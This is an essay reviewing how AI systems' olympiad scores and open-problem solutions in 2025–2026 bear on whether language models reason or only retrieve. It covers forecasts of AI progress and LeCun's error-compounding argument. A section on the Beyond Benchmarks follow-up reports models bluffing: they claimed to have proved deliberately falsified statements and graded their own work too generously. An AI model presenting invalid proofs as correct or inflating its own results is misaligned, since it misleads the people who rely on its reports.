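In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, Marcus and Davis called the performance "awfully impressive" but argued that some of the praise was absurd. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had suggested that the result might come to look like a moon landing, and they replied that the models had tied for 27th place in a contest for high-school students. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had forecast that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year, which they called "pure fantasy". Ten months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so their dismissal was at least far too confident.

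Davis and Marcus questioned whether the abilities of OpenAI's model would carry over to other fields, because they thought the odd style of its proofs showed that it was not simply a standard language model. The proofs read like the notes of someone reassuring themselves, and the model had solved the geometry problem with more than 300 lines of algebra, where Google's model gave a classical argument. Davis and Marcus were starting to reclassify the model on little more evidence than its prose style. OpenAI maintained that it was a language model predicting the next token, and the style could simply mean that it had submitted something close to its raw chain of thought. Readers did agree that the proofs were hard to follow. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a round-up of reactions, Colin Fraser calls one of them impenetrable and Google's proof of the same problem good.

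Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians and generally favourable to AI in research, objected to the way companies reported their tests, without claiming that the models had failed. He said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose methodology the company had not disclosed in advance. He also warned against comparing AI systems with each other or with students unless somebody other than the competing teams had chosen the test conditions. The objection is strong because a student who could hand in the best of a hundred attempts would be taking a different exam. Official grading answered only part of it, since the IMO confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct but did not review the system or how Google had run it.

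The MathArena team, which also wrote "Proof or Bluff?", was more optimistic about the July results than about the March ones. It judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had missed full marks on two of the IMO problems because of fairly minor logical errors, and that fixing them could bring large improvements soon.

### Known techniques, many attempts and the sixth problem

Some people accepted the scores but thought they showed little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the most detailed case in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). It used the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50.

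Part of the case is that contest problems reuse known techniques. Problem 3, the hardest that the models solved, concerns functions $f$ on the positive integers for which $f(a)$ divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all $a$ and $b$. The task is to find how large $f(n)$ can be compared with $n$. The obvious first step is to set $a$ and $b$ both equal to $n$, which shows that $f(n)$ divides $n^n$. The next is to try prime numbers. In the main case, $f(r)=1$ for every odd prime $r$. If such a prime divided some $f(n)$, setting $a=n$ and $b=r$ would show that $r$ divides $r^n - 1$, which is impossible, so $f(n)$ must be a power of 2. Both models took the same approach as human solvers, and Epoch AI thinks that a solver who keeps trying the obvious next step will solve the problem.

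That is a fair description of the problem, but most of the world's best students also rely on techniques they have practised, and 558 of the 630 contestants did not win a gold medal. To show that the models were only recycling, a critic would need to find close matches for their proofs in earlier solutions, or show that the models fail on new problems of the same difficulty that need an unfamiliar idea. Google could help by testing its model without the collection of solutions and the hints. In remarks that Willison collected, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years. Asked by himself whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, Litt answered "Obviously not", but he allowed that some or all of the obstacles might be solved soon or might already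 have been. Alpöge released the proof found with Claude in November 2026, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

Another argument is that many parallel attempts amount to search. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in ten attempts. In 32 attempts, it will write at least one correct proof about 97% of the time, but if it submits one at random, it will still be right only 10% of the time. With grid puzzles, a model can choose the most common answer, because all the right grids are identical. Two correct proofs may share hardly a sentence, so something has to read the attempts and judge which are valid. The judges from March, which gave about 19 points to solutions worth one, would have been nearly useless for this. If the gold medals came from search, the models had become much better at recognising a valid proof, which is a large part of what critics said they couldn't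 do.

The companies did not publish how often a single attempt succeeded or how the model chose among attempts, which they would have to do to settle how much search contributed. MathArena's tests give a partial answer. For each solution, it had the public models write 32 attempts and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. This improved the scores a good deal, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still averaged only 13 points. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got the same model to solve the same five problems as the gold medallists by prompting it through several stages, although in two cases the prompts included hints about the particular problem. Their result suggests that a public model already had much of the ability, which makes Petrov and colleagues' doubts about existing training methods look weaker.

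The models failed most plainly on the sixth problem, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered and putting a strip on each side of it in every row takes 4,048 tiles. The true minimum is 2,112, and no language model found it. We would expect a retrieving system to fail on a problem that calls for a new idea, but the failure doesn't distinguish the models from people, because only six of the 630 students solved the problem completely and 569 scored nothing. Problems with difficulty ratings between 30 and 45 would have been more informative, but there were none in 2025. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before.

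Epoch AI similarly argues that the medals revealed little new. In May, an earlier version of Google's model had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, so anyone who had followed the results closely should not have been very surprised in July. Epoch AI did credit the models with one real achievement, reliability, because they produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program could check for them. Four months earlier, the leading models had presented flawed proofs as correct on almost every problem.

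### The odds in 2022

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about the future of AI, including how likely an AI was to win a gold medal. Christiano published both forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, after an exchange with Yudkowsky the previous November. Christiano put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at an IMO between 2022 and 2025 at less than 8%, and the chance that one would solve the hardest problem at less than 4%. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance.

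They also agreed how much each outcome should count. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, and if none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit. A bit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

One bit of evidence doubles the weight on Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Christiano added in a comment that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to update less. The wording was also open to argument, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano preferred to count only an AI built before the contest, as he explained on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The July models appear to meet both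 versions.

The forecasts covered any kind of AI, and most of the commenters had specialised theorem provers in mind. One former IMO silver medallist pointed out that an algebra program could probably already solve the geometry problems. Christiano's forecast implied a chance under 8% that a general language model would do it, writing in English, since that chance couldn't be higher than the chance that any system would. Christiano was not one of the sceptics, and someone who believed that language models only retrieve should have given an even lower figure.

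Christiano had also foreseen that an AI might win gold without solving the hardest problem. He thought an AI was twice as likely to win gold as to solve that problem, because it would have four chances and in some years most of the problems are easy for a machine. He said that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his views in the same direction, but by less. AI systems won gold in more or less this way in 2025.

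### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, seven of the 666 students got full marks. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote, also called Xiaohongshu, had matched them. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and they had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers received its solutions for grading. These conditions were much closer to what Tao had asked for. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported the full 42 points for each.

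Perfect scores have removed the objection about the sixth problem. The "Proof or Bluff?" team had already dropped its conclusion in May. Its follow-up, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO and finds that leading models can "comfortably solve extremely challenging mathematical problems". Two other leading models scored much lower, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%.

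Models had also become better at grading proofs. GPT-5.4's grades for three models, including itself, came within one percentage point of the final human-reviewed scores. The reviewers were correcting machine-assigned grades, which may have made the agreement look closer than it was. Claude Opus 4.6 still overrated its own work, giving it 58.9%.

The team found that models kept bluffing even after they became able to prove things. It took statements from the abstracts of recent research papers, changed them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it spotted the error or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5% of the time. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95.2% on the olympiad, claimed to have proved 62% of the false statements.

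## Open problems solved in 2026: mathematicians and forecasters who reconsidered

A single correct proof of an open problem is strong evidence against the claim that language models only retrieve, provided the problem really was open. Mathematicians know no answer to an open problem, so a model that only retrieves has almost no chance of writing a correct proof. Olympiad results are weaker evidence because somebody knows each solution before the contestants see the problem, and most of the problems resemble earlier ones. A critic could therefore say that the gold-medal models had recalled something close enough.

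Sceptics can still object that the model merely recombined published methods, or that it tried so many routes that one of them was bound to work. A mathematician has to read the proof and trace its ideas to judge the first objection, while judging the second requires knowing how much computation the model used and how often it failed. Neither objection supports Chollet's 2024 claim that models could not combine pieces of old procedures into a new one on the spot, and the first contradicts it.

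### Bloom and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023, mainly for his own use. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post.

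GPT-5 had literally retrieved the answers. The episode also showed that someone has to search the literature before a model's solution to an "open" problem can count against the claim that models only retrieve answers.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. On Christmas Day, Barreto posted an AI proof of Problem 333, presenting it as the first that a language model had found by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. On 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used a second AI tool, Aristotle, to verify the logic.

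Price's method bears on Kambhampati's claim that a model cannot usefully criticise its own work. Price asked a chatbot for a solution, gave it to a fresh copy to check, and repeated this until the result looked workable. The checking must have helped, since Price says he lacks the mathematics to verify the solutions himself. But a separate tool produced the final certificate for Problem 728, much as in Kambhampati's proposal that a language model should guess and a reliable verifier should check. Barreto and Price also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they misled it into treating the problem as easier.

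In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of the problems Bloom listed as open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

### First Proof

Bloom's list couldn't show how often models fail, because people mostly post what works. Lauren Williams of Harvard and other mathematicians designed a test called First Proof to avoid this problem. Harvard's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* describes the first round, held in February 2026. The organisers collected ten lemmas (theorems proved on the way to a larger result) from mathematicians who had proved them but not published the proofs. They posted the lemmas online and gave AI companies and the public a week to prove them.

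As with an open problem, there was no answer on the web, but the organisers had a proof of every lemma to compare with and could count the failures. The results were mixed. Scientific American reported that the companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, though outsiders could not see how the companies had run those systems.

The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves, with ten new problems and four AI systems, and had 30 mathematicians assess the answers. They published the results on 10 June. The best system got six or seven of the ten basically right, and Scientific American graded this a C in its headline. Nature reported that the models had not matched top mathematicians.

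That comparison slightly favors the mathematicians, since each problem came from someone who had already solved it, and few people could solve all ten. The test is also small. A system that solves 65% of such problems in the long run would score between five and eight out of ten about 82% of the time, so a gap of one or two problems between systems means little. The result is still clear enough evidence against the retrieval claim, because a system that only retrieves should have scored close to zero.

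### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May, three weeks before those results, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing has about 2*n*, because almost every point has four neighbours.

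A finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when they differ by five steps in one direction, or by three steps in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 partners, which gives about 6*n* pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, it has 36 partners. Larger grids allow finer spacings, but the gain grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured, and most mathematicians believed, that no arrangement could do essentially better.

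The model found arrangements that do better. It used algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the proof and published a streamlined version. One of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

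The recombination objection fits this case fairly well, since the nine traced the crucial ideas to earlier work. But specialists also had access to those ideas and had not combined them. Bloom and three other mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how quickly sums and products must grow. In seven months Bloom had gone from correcting OpenAI's claim about ten problems to building on one of its proofs. When the company announced ten further results on 1 August, he called them "big news".

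Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying once AI started to solve them because, he told Quanta Magazine, "there is no point anymore". Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, received the Fields Medal in July and announced the same day that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the Riemann proof, wrote on X, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx". A Monash Lens article that used the post as its title reported that it had led mathematicians to rethink AI.

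The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn a few numbers into equally many new ones by adding and multiplying. One example turns $(x, y)$ into $(x + y^2,\; y)$. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, works out as

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2y\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1$$

The determinant is the same everywhere, and another polynomial map undoes this one by subtracting the square of the second number from the first number. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant can be undone by another polynomial map.

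Alpöge's counterexample, which came from work with Claude Fable 5, is a map in three variables. Checking it means calculating the determinant, confirming that all the variables cancel, and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step, on the day Alpöge announced it (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Other people posted checks in Lean the same day.

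Tao wrote on his blog, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that the map is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A rough count supports him. A polynomial of degree up to 5 in three variables has 56 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 168. Even if every coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3¹⁶⁸ candidates, or about 10⁸⁰. Claude may well have tried many routes, but it must have had good ideas about which ones to try.

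There is also direct evidence that the answer was not memorized. After the announcement, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude answered that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open.

### Gowers on what the models are good at

OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), included a result on Ramsey numbers. If every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of *k* colours, a large enough set must contain a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. The smallest such set has six points for two colours and 17 for three. Mathematicians wanted to know how quickly this number grows as *k* increases, and OpenAI's model proved that it grows faster than any exponential.

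Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote a few days later that he hadn't necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime, and that such expectations now had to be revised. He also noticed that almost all of the most famous problems solved had been settled by counterexamples. This bears on the objection about many routes, because a system that makes many guesses and can test each one is well suited to finding counterexamples.

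Gowers thought the pattern was harder to define than it looks, though. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, which can be rephrased as finding an example of a number beyond which every odd number is such a sum. Nobody would call the theorem a search for an example, because all the work is in proving this for every odd number beyond that point.

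The August results also removed one of the main motivations for Gowers's own research. His group at Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models now proved such theorems without the group's insights, and Gowers wrote that he and his colleagues had had to accept the "bitter lesson". The phrase is Richard Sutton's name for the repeated finding that general methods with a lot of computation beat systems into which researchers build their own understanding. That finding counts against Marcus's advice that designers should build the structure in.

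### Navier–Stokes and the Fields medallists

On 8 September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether solutions to the equations for a flowing liquid can start smooth and become infinite in finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the episode, as saying, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment."

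The day before, Buckmaster had announced a related result, obtained with Alpöge, for a simpler set of fluid equations, and had accused OpenAI of misconduct. He gave considerable credit for the construction to ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, took this credit as support for treating language models as a cultural technology, a means of passing on and using what a community has worked out. Guillen thought a new mathematical idea from a model should be a source of communal pride. This is a friendly form of the recombination objection, which accepts that the result is new but gives the model less of the credit.

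Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They grant in the first sentence that language models can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They regard solving a problem as a proxy for understanding, and solving a famous one as a sign of how far understanding has come. When a person solves a famous problem, years of talks, discussion and simplification usually follow, and the ideas may end up in a textbook. The medallists say that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work properly, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. They fear that a mass of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground".

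The signatories are among the people best placed to recognise a proof copied by a model, and they had every reason to report one if they thought they had seen it. Their complaint about plagiarism concerns the ideas used in the proofs, not whether the problems had already been solved. Tao's position had also shifted somewhat since an interview with Patel earlier in 2026, in which he discussed selection bias in reports of AI discoveries and expected combinations of people and AI to dominate mathematics for much longer.

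Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on 18 September, by which time more than 7,000 people had signed the original document. In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicts that the objections "will not age well". He points out that no single person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages written by many people.

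Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis, but he did not sign the letter either. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians want understanding in order to solve problems, while others want to solve problems in order to understand, and that he did not want to tell the first group that their temperament was wrong. Neither side argued that the models can't reason.

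### How many failures for each success?

On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger batch. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the figures four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major open problems and reported results on 372. OpenAI classed 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, though nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

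These figures help quantify the objection about many routes. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result used very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. If a written proof takes about 20,000 tokens, that is enough for 50 to 1,000 complete drafts. A thousand drafts is a lot by human standards, but far too few for a system with no idea which direction to take. If each failure cost as much as each success, the price per success rises about elevenfold, which is still modest for a problem that experts had failed to solve.

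Counterexamples made up only 21% of the results, so the pattern that Gowers saw in August did not hold for the larger batch.

The success rate depends heavily on who chose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom picked for interest and difficulty from the 652 still open on his site. Every model gets the same problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

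| Date (2026) | System | Open problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini, Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | Google DeepMind's agent | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| August or later | GPT-6 Astra, on Bloom's selection | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| October | OpenAI's model | about 4,000 | 372, including partial results | 9% |

The rows can't be compared directly, because the lists differ in difficulty and the October figure falls to about 6% if only full solutions count. OpenAI had also earlier announced a rate of 45% on another set of problems. Still, all four rows show a system that fails most of the time, which a list of successes leaves out. The failures show how reliable a model is, but they don't weaken the evidence that it does more than retrieve known answers, because a model that solves one open problem in 40 has still solved problems that it could not have looked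 up.

OpenAI published its prompts and a condensed account of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. Nobody outside the company can tell how many approaches the model tried for the rest. This matters less for judging whether a proof recombines existing ideas, since a mathematician can trace the ideas from the finished proof. The models also do better in some fields than in others. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had not done anything interesting in category theory, one of the most abstract parts of mathematics.

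### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 is about the function

$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

extended to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It holds that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every value of $s$ at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. These zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, by less than

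$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards. Up to one million there are 78,498 primes and the estimate is about 78,628. The gap is 130, and the formula allows 550.

Computers had checked trillions of zeros, but the hypothesis covers infinitely many, so a search for examples could only have refuted it. Unlike the Jacobian result, which needed only a counterexample, this proof had to show why no exception can exist.

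The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November had 17 million lines of Lean. Lean checks every step mechanically, so to confirm the result, people need to inspect only the final statement and the definitions it relies on, which are short. Nobody had yet checked OpenAI's October batch this way. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, and Rubinstein's separate checks also confirmed the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

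No one could have recalled this proof, and after 167 years of attempts it is very unlikely that an equivalent one had gone unnoticed in a journal. The result doesn't show what Claude would have done alone, because Alpöge guided much of the approach. It is therefore better evidence about whether Claude retrieved the proof than about how soon AI could replace mathematicians, which people who follow the field closely still disagree about.

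### Patel: from slow progress to 2030

Dwarkesh Patel doubted that AI would progress quickly, and in July 2025 he told the Limitless Podcast that he saw a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. He never shared Chollet's doubt that models could reason, and had argued the other side in their 2024 interview.

His main reason was that models could not learn as a worker does. A new employee may be of little use at first but improves over months by being corrected and noticing what works. A language model begins each new task with the same weights, and its notes are a poor substitute for experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he had spent a year and a half arguing that models were less productive because they lacked such basic learning abilities. This lack would explain how a model could do brilliantly on tests and still replace few office workers.

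On 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann proof, Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

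Patel credits much of this to mathematics. About two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why models that knew so much about so many fields never connected their knowledge to make a discovery. By November they had done so hundreds of times, and he cites OpenAI's statement that Navier–Stokes had taken 88 hours. Even if these results only recombine ideas from distant fields, that is what Patel had found missing.

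Patel accepts an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI research hardly needs either. A mathematician cares about a conjecture mainly for the theory it may lead to, whereas an AI company wants to know which change makes a model train more efficiently or perform better. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help a lot with that. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

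Patel also had evidence from inside the companies. METR, the evaluation group, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

Patel changed his view without claiming that models could now learn the way employees do. He argues that automated AI research will compress so much progress into a single year that AI will soon afterwards match experts in the other fields too. He no longer assumes that the abilities models lack will hold everything back until people supply them.

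### Erdil: 2040, and the other inputs

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looked at the same results and kept a median of 2040 for full automation. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he and Tamay Besiroglu had compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which involved more horsepower but also new methods in farming, transport, law and finance, and the growth of cities. Very smart AI systems would likewise be one part of a larger change. Thirty years from 2025 is 2055, so Erdil has probably moved his estimate earlier, although the podcast's title and his median may not refer to quite the same event.

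The second podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), brought together Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*. They disagreed most about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI research, the improved systems improve it further, and the loop continues for many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil is not very sceptical about capabilities, however. He expects that in 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

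The likelihood ratio helps to explain why the proofs moved Patel so much more. Suppose, using invented figures, that Patel had put a 30% chance on models soon being able to do first-rate research on well-defined problems, and that the year's mathematics was five times as likely if they could. His odds would rise from 0.43 to 2.1, and his probability from 30% to 68%. Erdil asks whether the loop keeps running when chips and data stay fixed. Mathematics would have advanced quickly in 2026 whether or not such a loop could run, so the ratio for his question is close to 1. If it is 1.2, someone who began at 15% would end at 17.5%. Both people would be updating correctly.

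Patel and Erdil differ over how closely AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof with far less effort than people can, and the result is beyond dispute. Researchers have to run a training method to test it, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the experiments use up chips, whose supply the software-only scenario holds fixed. Patel's examples apply best to the many small experiments that go into a model and need little compute, while Erdil's doubts apply most to the experiments that need a lot.

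METR's finding at Anthropic bears on this more directly than any theorem. A doubling in one year could be the start of a self-reinforcing loop, but it could also be a one-off gain from handing routine work to AI. If the rate doubles again in 2027 without a matching increase in chips, Erdil will have much more reason to move towards Patel's date. A levelling-off would support Erdil's date. Chollet expects AGI in the early 2030s, between their two dates.

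## Yann LeCun and Emily Bender: objections to the kind of system

Yann LeCun and Emily Bender object to language models as a kind of system, whereas Patel and Erdil disagree about how fast AI will improve. Both LeCun and Bender were still objecting in 2026. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, expects machines to match people in every field one day, but doesn't think language models will get them there. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, doubts that "intelligence" is a useful word for any of these systems.

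### Why long answers should go wrong

LeCun made one of his arguments in a series of tweets in 2023, which a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they add each token to the text and predict the next one from everything before it. Let $e$ be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If there is no way back, an answer of $n$ tokens is right only when no token does this:

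$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If the chance of error at each token, $e$, is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens is right about once in 23,000 attempts. Training can reduce $e$, but halving it only doubles the answer length a model can reach with the same chance of success. LeCun concluded that the remedy was a fluent model that was not autoregressive.

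On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun called the independence of the errors "a very strong assumption", but he kept using the formula. According to the trade publication PPC Land, his slides for a New York University seminar on 10 September 2025 described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Two months earlier, two language models had earned gold-medal scores with long written proofs.

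The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out. Whether it describes real models depends on the assumptions, and the weakest is that no error can be undone. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a chance $r$, at each token, of noticing and getting back on track. In a long text, the cases going wrong, $eP$, come to balance the cases recovering, $r(1-P)$, so the chance of being on track settles at

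$$P = \frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e$ at 0.01 and $r$ at 0.1, that is 91%, however long the text. If $r$ is only 0.01, it is still 50%.

DeepSeek's training of R1 is a fairly direct test of the formula. As the model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its chains of thought grew much longer. If their typical length went from 500 tokens to 5,000, the formula would require $e$ to have fallen about 74-fold, from 0.0037 to 0.00005. Training probably did make individual tokens more reliable, but the chains of thought also showed that the model had learned to stop and recheck its work. People once doubted that a model could learn this, because someone would have to write corrections for an enormous number of its mistakes. Reinforcement learning made those written corrections unnecessary, since the model produces its own mistakes and the reward favours the attempts that recover from them.

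The formula also treats every token as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the reliability of a long text depends on a few decision points. If only 20 tokens in 1,000 carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the answer is right 82% of the time. They add that models tend to make different mistakes on different attempts, which is why majority voting helps so much.

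The assumption that errors are independent also fails. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect for short outputs, then dropped to zero around a certain length, more steeply than the formula predicts. Apple's researchers had found a similar drop with the Tower of Hanoi. LeCun was right that models can fail badly on long outputs, but his formula underestimates accuracy before the drop and overestimates it afterward.

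Some theorists still assume that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that extending a text never brings it closer to a correct one, and suggests counting failed tests to measure that distance for computer code. But code easily breaks this assumption. In Python, a second definition of a function replaces the first, so a model can repair a faulty program by writing more of it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) assumes that a model cannot roll back an early error. An ordinary model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and leave that step out of its answer.

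The longer the outputs a model can get right, the smaller $e$ must be. For an even chance that an output of $n$ tokens is correct, $e$ must be about $0.69/n$. The table assumes ten tokens for each step of a plan or line of a proof.

| Output | Approximate tokens | Largest $e$ for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| A valid 500-step plan, written without tools | 5,000 | 0.00014 |
| One of o3's attempts at an ARC puzzle | 56,000 | 0.000012 |
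| The shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 760,000 | 0.0000009 |

The last row shows how much longer a correct result can be with a checker. It doesn't measure Claude's error rate, because Lean would have rejected faulty steps. The plans are cleaner evidence, since the models had one attempt and no outside help. Either the rate of permanent errors is tiny or the models repair most of their errors, and both contradict LeCun's claim that only a redesign could fix the problem.

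### Is a reasoning model still a language model?

Another reason LeCun gave in 2024 for calling these models' reasoning primitive was that they use a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas people think longer about hard questions. He told Fridman that systems able to plan their answers would probably appear within a few years, but that "the blueprint of those systems will be extremely different" from autoregressive models.

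o1 came out six months later and spent more computation on harder problems simply by writing more tokens. The programmer antirez argues that R1, whose design is public, is an ordinary language model in its basic structure. He also cites a project called S1, in which about a thousand training examples were enough to get a model to build complex chains of reasoning. To him this hints that predicting text had already given the models most of what they needed. If so, LeCun was right that reasoning systems were coming and wrong about the blueprint.

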